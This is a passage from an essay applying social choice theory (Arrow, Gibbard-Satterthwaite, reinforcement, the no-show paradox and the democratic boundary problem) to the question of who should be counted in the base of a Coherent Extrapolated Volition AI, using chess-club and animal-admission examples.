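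The second condition, independence, also fails when members vote over several rounds. Samet and Schmeidler note that independence is inconsistent with rules where opinions about people determine who gets to judge others. In the chess club, whether Emil gets in depends on what people think of Dora, because Dora votes for Emil once she's a member. Independence can still hold within a single round, while the list of voters is fixed.

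Another of their results comes close to the idea of a self-endorsing base. They ask how hobbits could decide who the hobbits are without circularity. One answer is to require that the rule's result stay the same however those it classes as non-hobbits change their opinions about the hobbits. Self-designation is the only rule that meets this requirement along with duality, monotonicity and independence. So under these conditions, a group's right to define itself becomes the right of each individual to decide whether they belong. But the test varies only the non-hobbits' opinions. If becoming a hobbit changes what hobbits think of each other, a group could pass the test and still vote differently next time.

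Self-designation can also go against a preference that everyone shares. Samet and Schmeidler illustrate this with two people who each care most about what the other reads, and the same problem arises for membership. Suppose Ann wants both herself and Ben in the base, Ben wants them both out, and each cares most about the other's place. Self-designation puts Ann in and Ben out, although both would prefer to have Ben in and Ann out. A procedure that is supposed to act on agreement shouldn't produce this result. Samet and Schmeidler show that it can't happen if everyone cares about their own place first and other people's second, but the people in a base have good reasons to care a great deal about who else is in it.

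### Votes that nobody casts

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this can happen under every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order.

As with Arrow's theorem, one way to avoid the impossibility is to limit the rankings voters can have. In the model by Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou that Berga and colleagues relied on, preferences over groups are *separable*, meaning that each candidate is either good or bad for you whoever else gets in. The strategy-proof rules that leave the outcome up to the voters are then those called *voting by committees*. For each candidate, such a rule specifies which sets of supporters are enough to get that candidate in. If the rule treats all voters and all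 candidates alike, it elects anyone with at least *q* votes, where *q* is a fixed quota.

You have no reason to vote dishonestly here, because your vote on Dora can affect only whether Dora gets in, and with separable preferences, whether you want her in doesn't depend on who else gets in. If preferences aren't separable, you may have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose Ann most wants to add both chimpanzees and dolphins, but thinks adding only one of them would be worse than adding neither. If she expects the dolphins to lose, she should vote against the chimpanzees, even though they're in her favourite group.

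Barberà and colleagues chose quota voting for their multi-period model partly because it is strategy-proof in a single vote, so any strategic voting must come from the later periods. Looking ahead can by itself make preferences non-separable. For example, Ann may want Dora in the chess club only if Dora can't then bring in Emil. Membership dependence can do the same if Ann expects being in the club with Dora to change her own view of the other candidates. But within one round, the theorem requires only that each *R*(*i*, *B*) be separable at the present base.

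Cho and Saporiti prove a related result about deciding who belongs to a group. Any rule that is strategy-proof and efficient and treats equals equally must be a form of voting by committees. These rules include Samet and Schmeidler's, but also some dictatorships and oligarchies.

An AI that computes volitions doesn't collect ballots, so Ann can't submit a false one. Whether these theorems still apply depends on what the AI computes. It could work out which outcomes the extrapolated Ann prefers, or it could simulate her deliberating and use her verdict. In the second case, if Ann knows what the AI will do with her verdict, she can choose it for its effects. She might say she wants chimpanzees or nothing, as a bargaining position, when she'd happily have accepted dolphins.

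Arbital's remedy, in the case of the contributors' check, is to delete such thoughts. A designer could extend the deletions to votes on membership.

Deleting everything that looks like strategy would be a mistake. When Ann votes against Dora because Dora would bring in Emil, she's making a prediction, and CEV is supposed to give people more knowledge of that kind. I think a workable test is to ask what Ann would want if somebody else were making the decision and would never hear her opinion. If she'd still hope that Dora stayed out, her reason is about Dora, but if she'd now be glad to see the dolphins admitted, her earlier refusal was a tactic. An AI that used Ann's preferences between outcomes, including their later consequences, would pass this test without deleting anything.

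Strategy-proofness still means something when nobody can lie. If the AI misreads Ann's volition under a strategy-proof rule, the mistake can never give her an outcome she likes better than the one from a correct reading. Under other rules, it sometimes can. For example, Dora won when the AI added up Ann's and Ben's numbers. If the AI had wrongly concluded that Ben felt three times more strongly than he did, nobody would have joined, which is what Ben wanted.

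So Ben has a reason to want the AI to misread him. Before the AI runs, he could work himself up into a fury about Dora, or join a movement whose members encourage each other's anger. A good extrapolation might discount this fury, since Ben on reflection might not endorse a feeling he had cultivated for the purpose. But CEV also gives people a say in how the AI extrapolates them. People with settled doctrines could favour a method that treats settled doctrine as strength, and people with intense emotions could favour one that measures emotion.

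A strategy-proof rule would remove that temptation for Ben's own reading, but voting by committees does this by ignoring how strongly members feel. CEV takes strength of feeling into account, which offered a way around Arrow's theorem but also gives people a reason to influence how the AI measures that strength.

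## Axioms that compare larger and smaller electorates

Arrow's theorem and the results about strategic voting concern a single set of people who might hold different preferences or cast different ballots. Other axioms compare different sets of people, such as two clubs before and after they merge, and assume that nobody's ballot changes when others join. That assumption is safe in an ordinary election, because counting Ann's ballot together with the next town's doesn't change what she marked. But an AI that adds the next town to the base may have to extrapolate Ann again alongside the new people, and her ballot could change as a result.

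### Two groups that agree

*Reinforcement* is the axiom that if two groups with no members in common each choose the same option, they should also choose it when they vote together. If there are ties, the options that win the combined vote should be exactly those that win in both groups.

A *scoring rule* gives each option points for its place on every ballot, such as two for first, one for second and none for third, and elects the option with the most points. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) restates a 1975 theorem by H. Peyton Young about which rules satisfy reinforcement. Suppose there is no limit on the number of possible voters, and a rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and lets a big enough group overrule any group of fixed size. Then the rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule.

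The proof describes a group by how many people hold each ranking. Three options have six possible rankings, so a list of six numbers describes any group, and merging two groups adds their lists. By reinforcement, if *x* wins at two lists, it also wins at their sum. The lists at which *x* wins therefore form a region with no dents, which Young could separate with a flat boundary from the region where *y* wins. A flat boundary corresponds to giving each ballot a fixed number of points for or against *x*, as a scoring rule does. Adding the lists assumes that people keep the same rankings when the groups merge. If some people's rankings changed, the merged group's list wouldn't be the sum of the other two, and reinforcement wouldn't restrict who wins there.

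A drawback of scoring rules is that every one of them sometimes fails to elect a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one are called *Condorcet-consistent*, and none of them satisfies reinforcement. Brandt, Dong and Peters give a short proof with nine voters, who here are choosing which animals to admit next.

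| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Chimpanzees | Dolphins | Elephants |
| First | 2 | Dolphins | Elephants | Chimpanzees |
| First | 2 | Elephants | Chimpanzees | Dolphins |
| Second | 2 | Chimpanzees | Elephants | Dolphins |
| Second | 1 | Elephants | Chimpanzees | Dolphins |

In the first group, each animal beats one rival by 4 to 2 and loses to the other by 4 to 2, so the rule could choose any of them. Suppose it chooses chimpanzees. (If it chooses another animal, the same argument works with the animals in the second group relabeled to match.) In the second group, chimpanzees beat elephants by 2 to 1 and dolphins by 3 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule has to choose them. By reinforcement, the rule should also choose chimpanzees for all nine voters together. But among the nine, elephants beat both other animals by 5 to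 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule has to choose elephants.

Those last totals depend on everyone keeping the same ballot. If meeting the second group led just one dolphin supporter to rank chimpanzees above elephants, chimpanzees would beat elephants by 5 to 4 and there would be no contradiction. Brandt, Dong and Peters found by computer search that the conflict already arises with eight voters, and that a rule can avoid it with seven.

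The conflict between reinforcement and Condorcet's principle can be partly avoided if the AI needs a whole ranking of the options. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, showed that Condorcet's principle is compatible with a version of reinforcement under which, if two groups would choose the same complete ranking, so would their union. They also showed that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that satisfies both of these and two milder conditions. It picks the ranking that agrees with voters on the most pairs of options, added up over all voters. In the example, the two groups agree only about the top place, so the rule can put elephants first for all nine. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) points out that Kemeny's rule still fails a stronger condition called consistency, which requires the union to keep every comparison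 that both groups agree on. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses consistency as one of the axioms that characterize the Borda count.

CEV isn't meant to be Condorcet-consistent, because it considers how strongly people feel. If the AI added up strengths of preference and chose the option with the largest total, it would satisfy reinforcement as long as those strengths didn't change when groups merged. A rule that admits any candidate with at least, say, 70% support would also satisfy reinforcement, because a candidate with that much support in each of two groups also has it in the combined group.

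A rule that requires a fixed number of approvals can fail when two groups are combined. With a quota of three, two separate groups that each give Dora two approvals would both reject her, but the combined group would admit her. Yet fixed quotas guaranteed a self-endorsing base when opinions didn't change, while majority rule did not. The very permissive rule that admits anyone with a single supporter meets both conditions.

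### When staying away pays

*Participation* is the axiom that nobody should get a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. Some familiar voting rules violate it. Suppose eleven people use a runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No change | Chimpanzees | All mammals |
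| 3 | Chimpanzees | No change | All mammals |
| 4 | All mammals | Chimpanzees | No change |

If everyone votes, the runoff drops chimpanzees, and no change beats all mammals by 7 to 4. No change is the worst result for the four people who wanted all mammals. If two of them stay home, the runoff drops all mammals first, and chimpanzees beat no change by 5 to 4. Fishburn and Brams found that this voting method violates participation and called the problem the *no-show paradox*.

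A Condorcet-consistent rule would choose chimpanzees here, since they are the Condorcet winner, but with at least four options and enough voters, every such rule violates participation for some set of ballots. Hervé Moulin proved this in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988), using a proof that needed 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced this to twelve using a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true. They also used the program to find a Condorcet-consistent rule for four options that satisfies participation with up to eleven voters, so twelve is the minimum.

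Moulin showed that a rule called *maximin* avoids the paradox when there are three options and the rule breaks ties in a fixed order. Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. But even two candidates for membership make four possible bases, and a base of living humans has far more than twelve members.

The proof by Brandt, Geist and Peters adds and removes voters a few at a time. It starts from an electorate where we can assume by symmetry that the winner is *a* or *b*.

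1. Two people who rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* join. The winner must still be *a* or *b*, or they would have done better to stay away.
2. Suppose it is *a*. Two people who rank *a* last now leave. The winner must still be *a*, since they would prefer any other result and would have gained by leaving.
3. Someone who ranks *a* first joins, so *a* must win again. But by now *c* is the Condorcet winner, which is a contradiction.

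If *b* wins after the first step, a longer chain ends the same way. Each step derives the new winner from the old one, which is possible only because everyone else's ballot stays the same. If the newcomers also changed other people's minds, *a* could lose for reasons unrelated to the voting rule.

Scoring rules satisfy participation. Ann's ballot gives each option at least as many points as any option she ranks below it, so adding her ballot can't move an option she likes less ahead of one she likes more. Adding up strengths of preference satisfies participation for the same reason.

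### Six people who grow up together

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla are one possible base, and Dora, Emil and Fay are another. Here, *x* means admitting chimpanzees and *y* means leaving them out.

| Base | For *x* | For *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carla | Ann, Ben | Carla |
| Dora, Emil, Fay | Dora, Emil | Fay |
| All six, if nobody's mind changes | Ann, Ben, Dora, Emil | Carla, Fay |
| All six, extrapolated together | Ann, Dora | Ben, Carla, Emil, Fay |

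Each group of three favours *x* by 2 to 1. With fixed ballots, the six favour *x* by 4 to 2. But when all six grow up together, Ben comes to care about Fay's good opinion and Emil about Carla's, and both switch to *y*, which the six now favour by 4 to 2.

Majority rule hasn't violated reinforcement, because the axiom is about combining two lists of ballots without changing them. Majority rule would choose *x* from the ballots in the third row, but the AI gives it the ballots in the fourth row instead.

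Let *E*(*B*) be the list of rankings that extrapolation produces for the members of base *B*, and let *f* be the voting rule, so that the AI's choice is *f*(*E*(*B*)). Reinforcement and participation are conditions on *f*, but the unexpected result in the example comes from *E*, because the list for all six members differs from the combined lists for the two groups of three. A designer can't fix that by choosing a different scoring rule, because with two options, any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second elects the option with four supporters.

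### Holding the company fixed

One repair is to keep the interaction set, or imagined company, the same when changing who counts. If all six people grow up together no matter who counts, Ben and Emil always favour *y*. Each group of three then chooses *y* by 2 to 1, and the six choose *y* by 4 to 2. The theorems apply again, as long as the method of extrapolation is also fixed and nobody's wishes depend on knowing that they count.

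That includes the impossibility theorems, and they are harder to avoid than Arrow's. Samuelson objected to Arrow that only one set of preferences ever exists. But reinforcement compares different groups drawn from the same people, so a single population can be enough to produce the conflict. Suppose at least three people hold each of the rankings in the first group of the animal example, and at least two hold each of the other three possible rankings. Whichever animal a Condorcet-consistent rule chooses for the first group, the population contains three more people who can form the second group. Fifteen people are therefore enough, and none of their preferences has to change.

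The repair also requires the designer to choose whom each person grows up with. A designer could instead have each person grow up with their original group of three, regardless of who else is counted. Ben and Emil would then favour *x* throughout, and *x* would win all three votes. Both designs satisfy reinforcement, so the axiom can't help the designer choose between them.

The choice is harder when the base might add chimpanzees. To keep the company the same before and after they join, the AI could imagine humans growing up among chimpanzees even while chimpanzees had no vote. It would have to do the same for dolphins, elephants and anyone else who might join. Or it could leave all of them out of the company permanently, but then the members of a later base wouldn't have grown up together as Yudkowsky wanted them to.

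### Comparing whole extrapolations

The other repair lets the base determine who is extrapolated together, and applies the axiom to the whole procedure, *f*(*E*(*B*)). If the AI would choose *x* for each of two separate bases, it must also choose *x* for the two combined. No sensible voting rule can guarantee this. Suppose Ann and Ben each want *x* when extrapolated alone, but both want *y* when extrapolated together. A rule that follows unanimous wishes has to choose *x* for each of them alone and *y* for the two together, which violates the axiom.

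Whether the new condition holds therefore depends on how people affect each other, which is a psychological question. Majority rule would satisfy it if being in a group only ever moved people towards the side that already had more votes, because two majorities for *x* would then combine into one that could only grow. The liberals in Boulder moved in roughly this way, but in Sommers's mixed juries, the mere presence of a minority changed opinions. If the condition held because nobody could resist a majority, that would be a poor reason to trust the result.

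Requiring the condition could also defeat the purpose of having people grow up together. If being in the larger group made Ben and Emil wiser, the vote for *y* is the better guide, and a designer who rejected it for disagreeing with the two earlier votes would discard what Ben and Emil had learned. But if they switched only to please Carla and Fay, the earlier votes may be the better guide.

The AI could use the condition as a check rather than a requirement. Yudkowsky describes handling unpredictable volitions by "figuring it both ways and computing the spread". He has in mind the limits on predicting people, but an AI could do the same when separate and joint extrapolations disagree. In the example, it would postpone the decision about the chimpanzees until it understood why Ben and Emil had changed their minds. It couldn't check every split, though, because even a hundred people can be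 divided into two groups in more than 10²⁹ ways.

### Whether being counted helps your cause

If people's volitions change with the base, adding Ann can hurt a cause she supports even under majority rule. Suppose five members are split 3 to 2 in favour of admitting chimpanzees. Ann is also in favour, but two of the other supporters find her advocacy so tiresome that they change sides if they grow up with her. The table shows the votes for and against.

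| | The others grow up without Ann | The others grow up with Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't count | 3 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann counts | 4 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Counting Ann's vote adds one vote for chimpanzees, whether or not the others interact with her. If they do interact with her, two of them switch to voting against chimpanzees, whether or not her own vote counts. If the interaction set changes with the base, adding Ann to the base has both effects, and the chimpanzees' 3–2 win becomes a 4–2 loss. Brandt, Dong and Peters discuss an axiom called *positive involvement*, which says that a winning option should still win after someone who ranks it first joins. The whole procedure violates this axiom here, even though majority rule satisfies it.

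We can still say whether inclusion helps Ann's cause, but only if we specify what inclusion involves. If she can have a vote without becoming part of anyone's company, she should take it. If she can't have one without the other, she would do better to stay out, though she could know this only if she knew how the others would react to her.

Ann's own ranking might also change once she's included, but participation uses a single ranking to compare both results. If she wants chimpanzees admitted while she is outside the base but kept out once she's in it, a group decision to exclude them goes against her first ranking and agrees with her second. Fixing the interaction set removes this problem too, under the same conditions as before.

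Without that, inclusion could look like a success to people it had changed for the worse. If Yudkowsky's selfish 80% made the other 20% selfish too, the 20% would be on the winning side and have no complaint by their new wishes, even though, by their original wishes, including them had only added votes to the selfish bloc.

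## Whether a base's approval of itself justifies it

If a selfish majority makes everybody else selfish, the whole base will approve of its membership. That approval is a poor reason to trust the base. But because CEV lets the base decide who counts, its members' approval might also seem to be the best justification it could have. Democracies rely on a similar justification, and political philosophers disagree about how strong it is.

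### A vote on who may vote

The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised the problem in 1983. A group can govern itself by voting only if it already exists, so voting can't settle what he called "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". Arrhenius quotes and disputes this passage in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004). The argument has four steps.

1. A vote makes a decision legitimate only if the right people take part.
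2. People can disagree about who the right people are, so somebody has to settle that.
3. If only a vote can settle things legitimately, there has to be a vote on who may vote.
4. By step 1, that earlier vote is legitimate only if the right people take part in it, and people can disagree about who they are too.

Every vote therefore needs an earlier one to choose its voters, unless no vote chose the first voters. Whelan concluded that democracy has a limit, and that admitting this might moderate people's claims for it.

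The problem can come up in real disputes. Arrhenius points out that a referendum in Northern Ireland, or in the whole United Kingdom, could approve Northern Ireland's place in the UK. An Irish nationalist would regard either electorate as gerrymandered, even though both sides could be dedicated democrats.

Although a self-endorsing base *B* can end the series in a circle, with its members chosen by its members, this doesn't settle which base to use, because more than one base can endorse itself. The founder *a*, who was content to decide alone but would share power once *b* or *c* was present, had two self-endorsing bases, {*a*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, each with its own members' full approval. Asking either base to judge the other assumes that we already know which one to ask.

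Political liberals face a version of this problem. They hold that a political principle must be acceptable to all reasonable people, and this requirement must itself be acceptable to all reasonable people. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, argues that this isn't enough, because many different groups could each accept a principle that gives a veto only to their own members. A political liberal has to claim that their principle is true, not merely that the people it gives a veto to accept it.

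Arrhenius rejects step 3 of the regress by distinguishing a decision method from the ideal it serves. Utilitarians who support democracy do so because they think it makes people better off, so they can give votes to whichever people would produce the most welfare and don't expect voting to choose the voters. If democracy is itself the ideal, Arrhenius thinks it already includes a standard for membership, which is that the people a decision affects should have influence over it.

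Either way, the justification for the electorate comes from outside the vote. For CEV, it would have to come from Yudkowsky's purposes in proposing it. He lists several, including helping people, not hijacking humanity's future, and giving nobody a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. These purposes can support different bases. Counting the people who could start a fight is enough to prevent one, but the aim of helping might also be a reason to count creatures who couldn't.

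### When exclusion produces its own approval

Keeping Dora out of the chess club removes her vote. If Ann's volition depends on who the members are, excluding Dora also removes any effect she would have had on Ann, so Ann's approval of the club is weaker evidence. The founder *a* is content to decide alone only because *b* and *c* aren't there to change what *a* wants.

But *a*, *b* and *c* approve of their base of three only because they're together. If we dismiss approval whenever the membership helped cause it, we have to dismiss theirs too. To prefer the larger base, we need to know why *a* changed. Perhaps *a* came to understand what *b* and *c* stood to lose, or just wanted them to be friendly.

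Yudkowsky's case of the selfish 80% is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about founders, because it starts with everyone included. In his example, the bloc might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent sentient beings. Selfish voters would lose nothing under this rule, and the victims can't vote because they don't exist yet. The table shows how the bloc's two ways of dealing with the other 20% would affect approval in a base of 100 people.

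| What the bloc does | Members | Members who approve of the rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Expels the other 20 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Makes the other 20 selfish | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Approval becomes unanimous in both cases, although nobody has found a better argument for torture.

One of Yudkowsky's questioners was uneasy that CEV didn't rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that the questioner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, but that an AI can learn about such rights only from people who perceive them. If most extrapolated people don't perceive a right, the AI has no other source to learn about it from.

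This is a good reply to somebody who expects the AI to discover the right answer without asking anyone. It doesn't show that the bloc is right, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He says that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He guesses that humanity's volition would produce a bill of rights, and that the majority would then say those rights should never have depended on a vote. So a base could approve of its own membership and still condemn the procedure that produced it.

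He also replies that people who think most humans are rotten must be comparing humans with something nicer, and since they can imagine it, extrapolation can find it in their minds. This reply works as long as those minds are in the base and stay as they are. In the 80% case, the people who can imagine something nicer may be the 20% whom the bloc expels or corrupts.

Yudkowsky's later fallback on Arbital discards the uncaring decision processes, and his defence of this doesn't rely on the base's approval. If the bloc thinks it's fine to act unilaterally, it has no principled complaint when others unilaterally remove it, which Yudkowsky calls "poetic justice". This argument rebuts the bloc's objection by the bloc's own standards, but it doesn't show that the remaining members are the right people to decide. It also doesn't work against a base that excludes chimpanzees because it honestly believes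 they don't matter.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described people who stop wanting what they can't have. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they're sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if it has adjusted to the available options through a process the person didn't choose and may not notice. He used the idea to argue against utilitarianism. If people are content with very little because they have given up wanting more, their contentment doesn't show that they have a fair share.

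In CEV, the closest match to the fox would be people who had no vote and had come to think they shouldn't have one. Their agreement would make the base look more legitimate, even though their exclusion had caused that agreement. The founder *a* is less like the fox, because *a* could include *b* and *c* at any time. The corrupted 20% are also different, because other people set out to change them. But in all three cases, an arrangement causes an attitude, and someone then offers that attitude as a reason to keep the arrangement.

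Elster didn't want to dismiss every preference shaped by circumstances, since people also learn from experience. One sign of learning is that it lasts. Somebody who moves to a city and learns what it has to offer doesn't forget it after returning to the country, while a merely adaptive preference tends to change back when the person's options do.

An AI could try a similar test on *a*. It would extrapolate *a* with *b* and *c*, then continue without them but let *a* keep the memories. If *a* still wanted to include them, the change would look more like learning. If *a* drifted back to being content alone, either base's approval of itself would show little except whose company *a* had recently kept. The test can go wrong, because bullies can make a person selfish and the selfishness may remain after they leave. The AI would still have to check what *a* had learned and whether it was true.

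### What approval is good for

A base's approval of itself could be evidence that it has the right members, even if the approval isn't what makes them right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider this kind of defence for letting the people an AI affects decide what it should do. The defence relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters' mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. If 101 such voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance.

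Both assumptions are doubtful for a base voting on itself. People who have grown up together will share mistakes, and if all 101 always vote alike, the majority has the same 60% chance of being right as one person. Members may also do worse than chance when voting on whether to share their own power. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem, and that the theorem assumes there's a fact to be right about. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their main motive for letting people vote, which is uncertainty about whether such facts exist.

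They suggest that because nobody can prove which rules an AI should follow, democratic approaches try to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say. But this takes who is affected as given, and that is subject to the same uncertainty. For example, proving that chimpanzees should have a vote is no easier than proving how an AI should treat them.

A more modest claim is that a good base must approve of itself, though this approval isn't enough to make it good. Suppose a project counts only its contributors' volitions, and after long reflection the contributors all think that everyone on Earth should count. An AI that kept acting for the contributors alone would be following their volitions on every question except whose volitions should count. Their rejection of their own base is a strong reason to change it.

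As a strict requirement, though, self-approval gives the wrong result in Yudkowsky's case. The full base fails because 80% of its members vote to expel the rest, and the selfish bloc passes because it would keep itself. The requirement also rules out every base for Ann and Ben, because the membership never settles. So when a base rejects itself, an AI should investigate why. The contributors rejected their own base because they thought it was unfair to other people, while the bloc rejected the full base because its members wanted more for themselves.

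The best defence of CEV here is that every alternative also needs a starting point. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The programmers need a satisfactory definition of volition before they can ask for a better one, and he admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The same regress applies to parliaments, expert panels and the founders of countries. It shows that no base can get all its authority from a vote, but some starting bases may still be better than others.

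But the programmers can't call their choice a mere starting point if it determines the result, as the choice of whether to include *b* does. Yudkowsky worries about similar influence when he discusses what programmers should do if CEV gives an unacceptable result. He would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and says they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen solutions for one they like. A programmer who knew all the self-endorsing bases and chose a starting point that led to the one they preferred would be doing the same on the first try.

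### Why start with living humans?

Yudkowsky's main argument on Arbital for counting every living human is that people could agree on it before knowing the results. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree, and Alice wants Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support a project that counts only hers. They have no reason to prefer this unless they expect Alice's volition to be closer to theirs than Bob's is. If they care about that, they may as well ask for their own volitions to count. Counting everybody is then an obvious option for them all to agree on.

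Yudkowsky worries that including mammals might be a mistake and that their extrapolated wishes might be horrible, but these worries apply equally to everyone outside the project. He recognizes this and relies instead on the fact that mammals neither support the project nor threaten it.

Infants and uncontacted tribes don't either. He includes them because it would be nastier to ignore powerless living people than powerless dead ones, because they'll be around in the future, because their relatives might take offence, and because including them keeps the boundary simple. But children born the day after the AI starts will also be around in the future, and so will some chimpanzees.

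The commenter who doubts that any boundary stands out adds that someone with many children might want to give weight to future generations, and asks what a person should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. They could divide all resources equally among living humans or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to either. A much richer future would ease the conflict between people who only want happy, normal lives, but it wouldn't resolve disputes between people who care what happens elsewhere, such as someone who wants wild forests on every planet and someone who can't bear the thought of the predation there.

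People who want animals in the base from the start can compare a base of only humans to a base of only men. The men might, on reflection, look after women well, but hardly anyone would think that justifies leaving women out, because the men might not, and then women would be harmed. Humans' record with animals is not reassuring, given how many they raise in factory farms. An AI might also spread wild animals to other planets or create huge numbers of digital minds, so even a small chance that humans wouldn't care enough could put a great many beings at risk.

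Yudkowsky thinks it's fair that people who want animals protected should have to use up some of their influence on it. That may be fair, but it treats protecting animals as something people want. If the people who care about animals have used their influence on other things, an animal's own interest in avoiding pain adds no protection.

The AI can give weight to animals' interests without giving animals a vote. *Who Should Decide?* separates who makes a decision from how they should make it and what the right answer is. One of its examples is which applicant should get a university job. The applicants have a great deal at stake, and a good panel treats them fairly without giving them seats. A designer could similarly require the AI to count a chimpanzee's suffering without extrapolating what the chimpanzee would do with absolute power. But the designer would have to set that requirement before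 the base votes, and Yudkowsky doesn't trust programmers to write such requirements correctly. He says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

### Counting everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle would determine the starting members without the base's approval. Arrhenius defends the principle with an invented referendum in which Americans vote on where to test nuclear weapons. They choose a site near the Mexican border, where the fallout would kill Mexicans, over one in Nevada, where it would kill Americans. Although every American had an equal vote, the result is wrong because no Mexican could vote.

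Whelan objects that the principle requires a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that an ideal can be right even if nobody can follow it exactly. An AI that computed volitions could follow the principle much more closely than a government can. But it might then have to extrapolate Ann together with chimpanzees for one decision and without them for the next. If her volition depends on the base, she could favour a wildlife reserve in one vote and oppose paying for it in another.

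The principle is also circular. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, points out that whom a decision affects can depend on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. For example, dolphins would be affected if the base decided to farm the oceans, but that decision may depend on whether dolphins have a vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in politics comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. For a superintelligent AI, it could mean including every creature within its reach, along with minds that don't exist yet.

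If the AI counts possible minds, somebody has to choose which ones. If it counts minds only once they exist, members can try to create supporters. A base could try to control this by letting existing members decide which minds to create. In Yudkowsky's example, the torturer's victims would then get a vote, though perhaps not before the torture began.

Membership dependence can also make the choice of base circular. Arrhenius suggests that a decision affects you in the relevant way if your interests are at stake. If your interests are whatever your extrapolated self would want, and that depends on who is in the base, the designer needs a base before working out whom to include in it. A narrower idea of interests, such as avoiding pain, would avoid this circularity but leave out most of what extrapolation is for.

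*Defining the demos* instead allows any set of people to govern themselves as long as they don't harm outsiders. They need to widen the vote only if they can't avoid harming others. This works well for a chess club, but a base directing a superintelligence would find it much harder to leave outsiders alone. The base also couldn't have the final word on what counts as harm, because the selfish bloc would then rule that it had harmed no one.

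### Choosing the largest base that would keep itself

Another standard is to pick the largest self-endorsing base. This has some appeal because it includes as many individuals as possible without forcing members to accept anyone they'd reject. If enlarging a base never makes it reject someone it would have included, the largest self-endorsing base contains all the others, so nobody can complain that another one would have included them.

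Without that condition, there may be no such base. Suppose a base of Ann and Ben would vote to stay as it is, and so would a base of Ann and Carla, but a base of all three would vote Carla out. Neither pair contains the other, they are the same size, and nothing about the pairs themselves favours Ben over Carla.

Even when there's a largest base, it can be a bad one. If the selfish bloc makes the other 20% selfish and everyone then votes to stay together, the largest self-endorsing base of humans includes all the corrupted people. The standard also needs a list of candidates. A designer who lists only humans will never find a larger base that includes chimpanzees, while a designer who lists every sapient being in the universe may find a base full of minds like parasitic wasps.

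A larger base has another drawback. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the more people an AI answers to, the less their preferences have in common. As a rough illustration, suppose each person independently finds 90% of the options acceptable. Ten people would all accept about 35% of them, and fifty people about 0.5%. CEV doesn't need unanimity, so it wouldn't run out of options that quickly. But an AI acting for the largest possible base might protect everyone from being turned into paperclips and do little else, which would be better for members who like the world as it is than for those who are starving.

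### Asking every reasonable starting base

A designer who can't tell which starting base is right could look for a result that the members of every candidate base would accept. The strict version of this test requires every reasonable starting base to lead to the same final base. A looser version requires only that the members of each starting base find the result acceptable, even if they would have chosen something else.

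The strict version would make the choice of starting point harmless. It holds in the earlier example, where the chimpanzees' weight approached 0.5 from any starting point. Yudkowsky's idea of surveying the possible starting rules and endpoints is close to the strict version, although he would accept several good endpoints. The looser version is more likely to succeed, since people who disagree about which base is best may still agree about which ones are acceptable.

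Both versions depend on which starting bases count as reasonable. For the founder *a*, the test succeeds if the list contains only {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, because they all lead to the base of three. Adding {*a*} to the list makes the strict test fail, and the looser test then depends on whether *a*, extrapolated alone, could accept sharing power. The decision to exclude {*a*} as unreasonable therefore largely determines the result, and if that decision is made by vote, somebody has to choose the voters.

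Agreement is also weaker evidence when the starting bases have a lot in common. In America in 1800, an electorate of landowners and one of all white men might both have refused to let women vote. If a designer tried only human starting bases and they all left the chimpanzees out, the designer would learn that the choice among human bases made no difference. To learn whether starting with humans made a difference, the designer would have to try at least one base that included chimpanzees.
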